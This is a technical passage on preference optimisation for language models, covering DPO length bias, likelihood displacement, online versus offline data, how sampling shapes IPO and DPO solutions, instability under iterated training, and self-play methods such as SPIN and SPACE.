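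Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found growth on this scale in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the paper's DPO model wrote answers about twice as long. Answers were longest when τ was small.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the growth differently. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that the derivative is larger for the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. This is true but misleading, because training changes the probabilities only by adjusting the model's parameters. The chain rule multiplies each derivative by that answer's probability, which cancels the difference, so DPO's gradient gives the two log-probabilities equal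 weight. The longer answer still has more influence, but only because its log-probability is a sum of more terms.

There are several ways to correct for length. Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward, which changes the loss to

−log σ(τh + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

When the winner is longer, the added term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less effect on the model. At matched answer lengths, this improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarisation. The method of Liu, Bai and colleagues instead reduces the weight of tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. Compared with DPO, it shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved benchmark results. SimPO's per-token average, described earlier, also removes the direct advantage of length.

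### Keeping the winner likely

The most common remedy for displacement is to add an imitation term like ORPO's, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the loss. Llama 3.1 and Nemotron were both trained with such a term. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further.

DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the winner becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. In the opening example, the winner's log-probability fell by 2 and the margin was 4. A penalty of 2 per unit of the fall would cancel that margin and return the loss to 0.693. A larger penalty would raise the loss above 0.693, so training would discourage the change.

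Razin and colleagues filtered the data by keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a drawback, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs unsuitable for a margin-based loss may still contain useful information.

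Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on both winners and losers before DPO, so that the losers are no longer rare when training starts to push them down. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a 47% win rate against the usual procedure when ChatGPT was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, the win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

More recent methods try to limit the fall in the winner's likelihood. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the loser's likelihood is necessary for preference learning and becomes harmful only once the loser is extremely unlikely, so it weakens the downward push on such losers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse. Adding its regularisation term to DPO kept the winners' likelihood roughly steady. SquaredPO, from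 *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), replaces the KL penalty. On a summarisation dataset, 99.99% of the winners that had become less likely in DPO's first epoch fell further in the second, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO.

Preventing every fall in the preferred answer's probability would be a mistake, though. Viano and colleagues note that a comparison doesn't show whether both answers are good, both are poor, or only one is good. If both are poor, the model should become less likely to give either. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

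Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood recalled facts better but didn't reliably write better answers. A slightly lower likelihood made outputs more varied and helped on new prompts. The researchers identified two signs that the likelihood had fallen too far. The first is a drop in entropy (the spread of probability) among the ten most likely next tokens, which suggests that other tokens are displacing those in the preferred answers. The second is a drop in the total probability of the most likely tokens, which makes the output more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer.

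## How the choice of answers to compare shapes the result

Who wrote the losing answer affects where training moves probability. More fundamentally, the choice of which answers to compare can change which answer the trained policy favours, even with the same judges, the same loss, unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

The compared answers come from the sampling distribution μ. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, so μ stays the same. In online training, the current model generates new answers, so μ changes with the policy.

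### Answers missing from the data

A fixed dataset contains no direct evidence about answers it lacks. Theorists measure how much this matters by coverage, the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all answers, where π is the policy and μ is the distribution that produced the data. A ratio of 50 means that the policy gives some answer 50 times as often as it appears in the data, so a mistake about that answer can count up to 50 times as much under the policy as it does in the training error.

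Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO and IPO need much better coverage than RLHF. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the compared answers come from the reference policy. Under global coverage, no possible policy has a ratio above some constant C. Under local coverage, this limit applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. In both cases, the trained policy's J is below the best value by at most the order of C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's answers. DPO's guarantee uses the global C, and RLHF's uses the local one, which is never larger.

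For a language model, the global C is too large to be useful. There are roughly 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the reference policy must assign at least one of them a probability of 10^(−470) or less. A policy that always gave that answer would have a ratio of at least 10^470. The local constant can be large too. In the earlier example of a faulty reward estimate, the KL-trained policy has a ratio of about 18,000 for the bad answer, even though its KL divergence is only 1.6.

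Like the earlier counterexample, Song and colleagues' counterexample for DPO has three answers, and the data compare only two of them, but here the reference policy never gives the third. If DPO's implicit rewards for the two compared answers are both 0.1 too low, the difference between them is still correct, so the loss is at its minimum. But at τ = 0.1, 63% of the probability goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

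RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. Its policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, and no change of policy can raise the average score by more than 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/τ. The separation depends entirely on the limit on scores, and Song and colleagues accept that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third answer an unlimited score. But developers can clip a reward model's scores, and nothing comparable limits an implicit reward.

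Their remedy keeps DPO's loss on the dataset and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh answers from the current policy. Nobody has to label these answers. They call the method HyPO, for hybrid preference optimisation (it has no connection with the HyPO described earlier). On a summarisation task, GPT-4 judged the results:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
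| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain on a chat model was smaller. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's.

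Leaving answers out of the comparisons doesn't always do harm, because a model can generalise to them. Song and colleagues consider a model that represents the second of three answers as the midpoint between the first and the third. Suppose that the reference policy is uniform, the data compare only the first two answers, and 73% of judges prefer the second. At τ = 1, DPO raises the second answer's odds over the first by a factor of e, and the shared representation raises the third answer's odds over the second by the same factor. The probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both compared answers are now less likely, as in the cases of displacement described earlier, and the third answer has gained the probability they lost. If the third answer really is better than the second, the model has found the best answer without any data about it, but otherwise the model has become worse.

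### Training on fresh answers

The theory suggests that online training should do better, and experiments support this, although coverage is only part of the reason. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on four datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and relabelled all the pairs. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size as the policy on the same labels, then used it to judge fresh pairs from the current policy. Both used the IPO loss and the same labels, so the online runs had no extra information from the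 larger model.

A policy that moves further from the starting model has more chances both to improve and to over-optimise, so the study compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline runs covered several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting chosen in earlier tuning on summarisation. The comparison was therefore fairly generous to offline training on the other three datasets, although it did not account for the extra computing that online training needs.

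To test whether coverage explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run. Training on those pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When they shuffled the pairs, the results were little better than with the original offline dataset, even though the answers and labels were the same. Chatbot Arena was a possible exception, with results much closer to those of online training. Partial shuffling did no harm up to a point, after which performance dropped sharply. Developers can therefore probably use answers from a slightly out-of-date version of the model, which takes less computation than generating new ones at every step.

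Better answers didn't close the gap either. In another test, the final online policies wrote both answers in each pair, and the large preference model judged them. Offline training on these high-quality pairs improved the starting model only slightly, less than training on pairs written by a model close to the starting one. Answers seem to be useful when they resemble what the policy would write at that point in its training, whether or not they are good.

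One possible reason is that the squared penalty on margins in these losses acts like the KL penalty only when the policy itself generates the answers. Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies became better at telling winners from losers in the dataset, reaching 60% to 70% accuracy. The online policies stayed slightly below 50% but still generated better answers. The experiments used small models and an automated judge, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models.

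### Good answers that the model rarely writes

Sampling from the current policy is weak at finding answers that the policy rarely gives. The problem is worst when τ is small, because IPO lets the odds change by a factor of up to e^(1/τ). At τ = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, so an answer that the reference policy gives once in 20,000 times could be common under the best policy. At τ = 0.01 the limit is about 10^43, and the best policy could often give an answer that sampling will never find.

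Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, turn this into a lower bound. They study INPO, which repeatedly collects comparisons on the current policy's answers and doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. They construct a case in which INPO, with high probability, makes no useful progress until the number of comparisons is of order e^(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.01, there is at least an even chance that the policy is still far from the solution after 9 billion comparisons. At τ = 0.1, the same formula gives only one or two comparisons, so the bound is uninformative at that setting. The bound also describes a worst case, and real reference policies may give good answers often enough to avoid it.

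The remedies deliberately sample unfamiliar answers. XPO, an earlier method for Bradley-Terry preferences, compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference policy's answers, leaving more probability for answers that policy seldom gives. Nan and colleagues instead train a separate explorer policy to find answers in poorly understood parts of the problem, and compare them with answers from earlier versions of the model. They also add a term that raises the likelihood of the model's own recent answers, which keeps the exploration from destabilising training. They prove that this approach removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a simplified version beat the other methods they tried while using the same amount of compute.

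### How the sampling distribution changes the best policy

Coverage and exploration concern what training can learn from limited data. But even if every answer appeared in the data and the preference probabilities were known exactly, the choice of μ would still matter, because IPO ranks answers by their average win rate against μ. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*.

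Take three answers. A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A beats both of the others, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO's solution is:

| Answers in the data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 56% | 31% | 14% |
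| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 10% | 88% | 2% |

The rows differ only in how often each answer appears. When C is common, B has a higher average win rate because it beats C so reliably. A comes first only if C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled answers. DPO ranks answers by the same average win rates, so its order changes at the same point.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sampling distribution μ, there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank the Condorcet winner first. If developers can fit μ to the preferences, some μ always succeeds. For example, if nearly all the sampled answers are the Condorcet winner, it wins about half of its comparisons, since most are against itself, while every other answer wins less than half. Choosing such a μ requires some idea of which answer wins. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating this from earlier comparisons but leave the method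 to future work. They point out that people and well-trained models already produce good answers more often than a uniform sampler would, which moves μ towards one that works.

Getting the whole order right is harder, and sometimes no μ can do it. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, C 75% and D 55%; B beats C 95% of the time and D 75%; and C beats D 60% of the time. Majorities then rank the answers A, B, C, D. But A's average win rate exceeds B's only if A and B together appear more than twice as often as C and D together, while C's exceeds D's only if C and D appear more than twice as often as A and B, and these conditions can't both hold.

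The order stays the same under every μ if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that when A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. The three-answer example fails it because A beats C less often than B does.

Even when μ can't change the order of the answers, it affects how strongly IPO separates them. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with two good answers scoring 1 and 0 and a bad one scoring −5. Both good answers beat the bad one more than 99% of the time, so comparisons with it barely show which of them is better. At τ = 0.1, IPO favours the better one by 1.3 to 1 if 90% of the sampled answers are bad, and by 8 to 1 if only 10% are. Chen and colleagues prove that this sharpening occurs whenever a small group of competing good answers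 scores far enough above a long tail of bad ones, which seems a fair description of most prompts. Sampling from a better model can therefore make the trained policy less varied even though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

DPO's solution, by contrast, doesn't depend on μ when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and Chen and colleagues prove that it does depend on μ whenever the model fails. In the example, DPO would favour the better answer by about 22,000 to 1 whatever the mix. They also prove a sharpening result for DPO, but it concerns weighted averages of the gaps between answers after small changes to μ, and it can apply only when the Bradley-Terry model fails.

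### Feeding the trained model back into training

Developers often repeat the whole process, using the trained model to write the next round's answers and sometimes also as the next reference policy. Chen and colleagues describe this with two settings. The first, α, controls how far the reference policy follows the current model. In each round, the reference policy is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy and π_ref the original reference policy. At α = 0 the reference policy never changes, and at α = 1 it is always the current model. The second setting, written m here, is the share of compared answers that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source π_0:

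μ_t = m π_t + (1 − m) π_0

Each round then solves the IPO problem exactly. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the new policy is

log π_(t+1)(y) = α log π_t(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + p(y ≻ μ_t)/τ

### Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate

Suppose there are three answers, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a, as in rock-paper-scissors. The original reference policy and the fixed source are both uniform. If the current policy is also uniform, every answer wins half its comparisons and the policy does not change. This leaves open whether a policy that starts slightly away from uniform returns to it.

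Write the three probabilities as 1/3 + d_A, 1/3 + d_B and 1/3 + d_C, where the small deviations d add up to zero. A gains when B is common and loses when C is common, so its win rate is 1/2 + am(d_B − d_C). Near the uniform policy, a deviation of d changes a log-probability by about 3d, and a change in a log-probability moves the probability by about a third as much. The update therefore becomes

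new d_A = α d_A + (am/(3τ)) (d_B − d_C)

and similarly for B and C. Now square the three new deviations and add them up. The cross terms cancel, and because the old deviations sum to zero, the squares of their differences add up to three times the sum of their own squares. Each round thus multiplies the total squared deviation by

α² + a²m²/(3τ²)

If this factor is above 1, small deviations grow and the policy circles around the uniform one without settling. It circles because the α term preserves the deviation's direction while the preference term pushes at right angles to it, which is also why the cross terms cancel.

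With a = 0.3, α = 0.5 and m = 1, the policy oscillates when τ is below 0.2. At τ = 0.1, for example, a policy that starts by giving A, B and C 40%, 30% and 30% of the time gives A 87% of the time after five rounds, C 80% after seven, and B 88% after eight. For the earlier three-way split of judges, where a is 1/6, the threshold is τ = 0.11.

Developers can prevent this by using a larger τ, a smaller α or fewer on-policy answers. Halving m halves the threshold, to τ = 0.1 in the first example. Raising α to 0.9 moves it up to about 0.4, and at α = 1 the policy is unstable at every τ, since the reference policy no longer pulls it back towards any fixed point. (Some algorithms designed for cyclic preferences do converge despite the cycles.)

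DPO is more easily destabilised than IPO. Near the uniform policy, the same small difference in win rates produces a log-ratio margin four times as large under DPO, so the second term of the factor is 16 times as large and the threshold for τ is four times as high. At τ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and m = 1, majorities of about 54% are enough to make DPO oscillate, compared with 65% for IPO.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which IPO converges from any starting point, for any preferences:

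α + (m/(2τ)) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

P is the table of preference probabilities. The norm ‖P − 1/2‖ is the most that the table, with 1/2 subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. For rock-paper-scissors it is √3 a, or 0.52 when a = 0.3, so the theorem guarantees convergence for τ above 0.52 when α = 0.5 and m = 1. When τ is between 0.2 and 0.52, small deviations die out, but the theorem does not cover large ones. With many answers, the condition can be far too strict to be useful. For 1,000 answers, the general bound on the norm is 999/2, which would require a τ of about 250 even with a fixed reference policy. The norm is also large when judges agree on a clear ranking, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

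### Consistent preferences can make it collapse

With a clear ranking, the risk is that the policy ends up giving a single answer almost every time. Two answers are enough to see why. If the better one wins with probability 1/2 + a, the difference between their win rates is a, whatever μ is. Each round keeps a share α of the current log-odds, adds (1 − α) times the reference policy's log-odds, and then adds a/τ. For α below 1, the log-odds settle at

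the original reference policy's log-odds + a/(τ(1 − α))

Repeated training converges to the result of one round with τ replaced by τ(1 − α). With a = 0.3, τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy gives the better answer 57% of the time after one round. Repeated rounds at α = 0.9 raise this to 95%, the same as a single round at τ = 0.1. At α = 1, the log-odds rise by 0.3 every round without limit, so the policy reaches 95% after ten rounds and 99.99% after about thirty. A large τ slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it.

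Chen and colleagues prove similar results for any number of answers under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. At α = 1, with some answers still coming from the fixed source, the policy converges to giving only the top answer. For α below 1, it never gives only the top answer, but it gets arbitrarily close when τ(1 − α) is small enough. Their lower bound on the top answer's probability is reliable only if the original reference policy is uniform or already ranks the answers correctly. They also say a more diverse reference policy can't fundamentally prevent this concentration, but for α below 1 it can offset much of it. In the two-answer case with a = 0.3, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a reference policy that favours the worse answer by about 400 to 1 leads to an even split.

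Training is partly meant to concentrate the model's output on the best answer, but this becomes a problem when several answers are nearly as good or when only a narrow majority prefers the top one. At α = 1, a 51% majority would eventually remove the other answer as completely as a 99% majority would, only more slowly.

### Simulations on HelpSteer

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored 35,331 model answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with at least four answers and built a table of preference probabilities for four answers to each prompt. To calculate the probability for each pair, they picked one of the five attributes at random and applied σ to the difference between the two answers' scores on it. This produced 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and they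 excluded the rest.

The random choice of attribute helps to create the cycles, because comparing every pair on the same attribute would have put the four answers in a consistent order. Even with the random choice, fewer than 2% of the tables were cyclic. Real labellers may well apply different criteria to different pairs, but the simulations don't show how often they do.

Chen and colleagues then ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each table, starting from a uniform policy. On the cyclic tables, larger values of α or m/τ produced larger oscillations on average, though with wide variation between tables. On the strongly transitive tables, these larger values drove the policy towards a single answer. The same general patterns appeared when they estimated each preference probability from only five simulated comparisons. DPO behaved similarly, except that α had little effect on the size of its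 oscillations.

The evidence that on-policy sampling causes collapse is weaker. Chen and colleagues list more on-policy sampling (a larger m) among the causes, but when they varied m and τ separately, a larger m slightly raised the final entropy on the strongly transitive tables, for both IPO and DPO. m also plays no role in the two-answer calculation. So when preferences are consistent, the reference policy and τ seem more important to control than m.

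These simulations moved straight to the exact solution for four answers in each round and did not train a language model. Tang and colleagues' online runs instead took one gradient step on each batch of fresh answers and kept the original reference policy throughout. Smaller steps let the policy adjust as its own answers change, so the thresholds for exact updates may not apply to that kind of training. The thresholds are more relevant to developers who train to convergence on each batch of data and then start the next round from the resulting model.

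## Training a model to prefer supplied answers to its own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also feeds each round's model into the next, but it needs no judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to get more out of a supervised fine-tuning dataset once ordinary fine-tuning has stopped helping. In each round, the current model writes one answer to every prompt. Training then applies the DPO loss, with the current model as the reference policy, to pairs in which the dataset's answer is the winner and the model's own answer is the loser. The newly trained model writes the losers for the next round.

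One prompt in the dataset asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer starts with a disclaimer about not having current data, then names buses as the usual choice historically. The fine-tuned model gave exact, apparently invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of SPIN, it gave a similar disclaimer and no percentages.

The winner seems better in this case, but SPIN labels it the winner only because it came from the dataset. Nobody compared the quality of the two answers, so if the model writes a better answer than the dataset's, SPIN still trains it to prefer the dataset's.

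### The two-player game behind the loss

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between two players. The main player is a function f(x, y) that should give high scores to answers from the dataset and low scores to answers from the current model π_t. With y from the dataset and y′ from the model, it tries to maximise

E[f(x, y) − f(x, y′)]

This gap could grow without limit, so they replace it with the logistic loss, which pushes less and less as the gap widens.

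The opponent is a policy whose answers should get high scores from f, so that the main player mistakes them for the dataset's. A KL penalty keeps it close to the current model, so it maximises

E[f(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward and π_t as the reference policy, so its solution has the usual form, π ∝ π_t exp(f/τ).

Generative adversarial networks, an older technique, train two separate networks against each other in this way. SPIN needs only one because it restricts f to functions of the form τ log(π/π_t), where π is a language model. For such an f, exp(f/τ) is just π/π_t, so the opponent's best policy is π itself. Training the main player therefore produces the next opponent automatically, and the whole round reduces to minimising the average of

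−log σ(τ h(y, y′))

The formula is the same as DPO's, but its derivation doesn't assume anything about how people judge answers. Pukdee and colleagues' result for winners and losers drawn from separate distributions implies that the Bradley-Terry model still holds. In that model, an answer's score is log(p_data/π_t), where p_data is the distribution of the dataset's answers.

### Where exact training would lead

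Two theorems describe what happens with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Theorem 5.2 describes when training stops, assuming the model can express p_data. If the current model already matches p_data, it minimises the loss for every τ, so training leaves it unchanged. If it doesn't match, there is some τ for which it doesn't minimise the loss.

The first half follows from symmetry. When both answers come from the same distribution, each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. The average loss therefore weights margins of z and −z equally, and if the loss is convex, this average can't be lower than the loss at zero. For the second half, Chen and colleagues show that p_data has a lower loss than the current model when τ is small enough.

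Theorem 5.4 gives the exact result of a round with the logistic loss, provided the model can express it:

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t (p_data/π_t)^(1/τ)

This also follows from the score above, since DPO's solution multiplies the reference policy by exp(score/τ).

Now take any two answers and let e_t be the log of the data's odds between them minus the log of the model's odds. Taking logs in the theorem gives

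e_(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ) e_t

Each round multiplies the error by the same factor, whichever answers we pick. Suppose the model gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time, while the dataset has them 80% and 20% of the time. The table shows how often the model would give the first answer.

| τ | Error multiplied by | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 65% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% | 76% |
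| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 88% | 72% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 99.996% | about 10^(−32)% |

At τ = 1, a single round reaches the data distribution. Supervised fine-tuning has the same optimum, so in this idealised setting self-play adds nothing. When τ is above 1, the model approaches the data distribution gradually. Between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots by less each round. At 1/2 it alternates between two policies forever, and below 1/2 the error grows. Chen and colleagues conclude from the theorem that training naturally converges to the data distribution, but their formula supports this only for τ above 1/2.

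The first three rounds used τ = 0.1 and the fourth used τ = 5. With exact optimisation, the model would have swung from one answer to the other during the first three rounds, by a larger amount each time. Benchmark scores instead rose steadily over those rounds, so training must have stopped far from the exact solution.

At the start of a SPIN round, the losers are sampled from the current policy. The gradient of the policy's log-probability, averaged over its own answers, is zero because the probabilities must add up to one, so the losers have no average effect on the first step. That step therefore points, on average, in the same direction as a step of supervised fine-tuning, scaled by τ/2. The losers have a systematic effect only after the policy has moved, when they push it further away from the old model.

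In the example with τ = 0.1, this push carries the policy from 60% through 80% and on towards 100%. Where it ends up depends on how soon training stops. Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs per round with a very small learning rate (5 × 10^(−7)), and cut that rate to a fifth for the last two rounds. In the theory, τ limits how far the policy moves, but in practice these settings probably did much of the limiting.

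Stopping early also matters because the real dataset has only one answer per prompt, so the loss can keep falling as the margin grows. The two-answer calculation applies only in so far as the model generalises across prompts. (The losers also differed from the theory. From the second round on, half of them were left over from the previous round.)

### What SPIN gained in practice

The main experiment started from a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts and answers from the same collection, so SPIN used no new supplied answers. They evaluated the models on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (resistance to common falsehoods), and on MT-Bench, which scores chat answers out of 10.

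| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | not given |
| SPIN, one round | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | not given |
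| DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | not given |
| SPIN, four rounds, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | not given |

More supervised training on the same source made the model slightly worse, while SPIN improved it by 5 points on average. When training continued on the first round's pairs, scores levelled off after about two epochs and stayed below those of a model given a second round with newly generated losing answers.

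The DPO model in the table started from the same checkpoint and learned from about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs rated by GPT-4. SPIN was slightly behind it after one round and ahead after two. But SPIN ran for four rounds, which took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs, whereas the DPO model had a single offline run. The leaderboard also measures mostly knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while DPO on UltraFeedback aims to produce answers that a judge prefers. Running DPO after SPIN added another 0.89 points, so the model could still learn from the GPT-4 ratings. A later test of a SPIN-style rule compares the two kinds of label more directly.

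Chen and colleagues describe the supplied answers as human-annotated, but OpenAI's models generated UltraChat's dialogues. The experiment is therefore a form of distillation, in which a model with 7 billion parameters learns to write more like a stronger one. SPIN is useful here because it needs no more answers from the stronger model once the dialogues have been generated. The results provide little evidence about how well the method works on answers written by people.

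### Imitation has a ceiling

SPIN trains a model to match the distribution of the supplied answers, so it doesn't push the model beyond that distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of supplied answers limits performance, and suggest changing the target during training as future work. Methods based on judgements of the model's own answers don't have this particular limit, and some instead seek a Nash policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

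A model that starts above the ceiling can get worse. If it gives the better of two answers 80% of the time and the dataset contains that answer only 60% of the time, exact training at τ = 1 lowers the model's rate to 60%.

Even when the dataset is better overall, many individual labels will be wrong as judgements of quality. In the earlier example, the model is at 60/40 and the data at 80/20. If the first answer is the better one, the dataset supplies the better answer and the model the worse one in 32% of pairs. The reverse happens in 12%, and the two answers are the same in the other 56%. So 27% of the pairs with different answers mark the better one as the loser. These labels are correct for imitation, because they stop the policy at 80% when τ = 1, but a developer who wanted the best answer every time would regard them as label noise.

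The model may also imitate the wrong feature of the supplied answers. When asked to compare the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, with that of its neighbours, the starting model wrote as though the prompt had included a source text, which it had not. After three rounds of SPIN, the model began with a disclaimer like the one in the dataset's answer, but then attributed a forecast of 2.3% annual growth to a 2019 PwC report. The dataset's answer had no figures. The disclaimer is easy to learn from such pairs, but leaving out doubtful figures may be harder.

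### When the two answers become hard to tell apart

The training pairs also become less informative as the model approaches the data distribution, because its own answers become harder to distinguish from the supplied ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, blame this for SPIN's instability in their tests, where its average score peaked in the third round and then fell.

If the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the SPIN loss for that pair is constant, whatever the policy. Some have argued that any policy would therefore be optimal once the model matches the data distribution. But two long answers from the same distribution will almost always differ, and the loss then still depends on the policy. Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the distributions match, and with the logistic loss the matching policy is the only minimum.

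Noise is a more likely cause. Once the model matches the data, which of the two answers counts as the winner is random, but the model can still lower DPO's loss by memorising the labels. A small τ could add to the problem, because exact updates are unstable when τ is below 1/2.

SPACE replaces the comparison within a pair by a separate classification of each answer as supplied or generated. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, an established way to learn a distribution by telling its samples from those of a known one. With equal numbers of both kinds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer came from the dataset as p_data/(p_data + π_t). In the running example, this is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, for the first answer and 33% for the second. SPACE makes the same prediction with the policy in training in place of p_data, and minimises the average of

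−log σ(a(y)) − log σ(−a(y′)), where a(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x))

The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are right, which happens only when π = p_data. Wang and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2, and in Theorem 3 they prove that a model that has reached the data distribution stays there. SPIN already has the second guarantee by Theorem 5.2, although they present it as an advantage over SPIN. SPIN at τ = 1 also reaches the data distribution in one exact round. SPACE has no τ to choose, so part of its advantage over SPIN at τ = 0.1 may come from its log-ratios having the right scale.

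SPACE and SPIN differ more clearly in how they treat the winner. In the first round of the SPACE paper's SPIN run, the dataset's answers became less likely, as winners often do under DPO. SPACE's loss has a term for the winner that rises whenever the winner's probability falls. With SPACE, those answers became more likely in the first round, and their log-ratios stayed near zero in later rounds.

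SPACE should mostly avoid the weakness that Gorbatovski and colleagues found in other losses that score answers separately. Its target, log(p_data/π_t), is a ratio of two probability distributions for the same prompt, so training doesn't have to fit an unknown constant for each prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained two models on 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged scores across ten tests. The SPIN scores are from its best round of five and its last round.

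| Starting model | Before training | SPIN, best | SPIN, last | SPACE, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B (fine-tuned only) | 44.88 | 48.25 | 47.26 | 49.00 |

SPACE also beat supervised fine-tuning that used all 200,000 examples when both started from Mistral-7B. Generating three answers per prompt instead of one raised scores in the first two rounds, but the scores were equal by the third, and generating three made each round take nearly three times as long.

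### Adding the first model's answers

A largely overlapping team tried a different remedy in T-SPIN. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, give each prompt a third answer, written by the model as it was before any self-play. Training favours the dataset's answer y over the latest model's answer y′, and y′ over the first model's answer y₀. The loss is

−log σ(τ log(π(y)/π(y′))) − w log σ(τ log(π(y′)/π(y₀)))

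with τ = 1 and w = 0.1 in the main experiments. The first round uses w = 0, since y′ and y₀ then come from the same model. The idea is that even when the latest answers have become hard to distinguish from the dataset's, they should still be clearly better than the first model's. That ordering is another assumption about quality that nobody checks.

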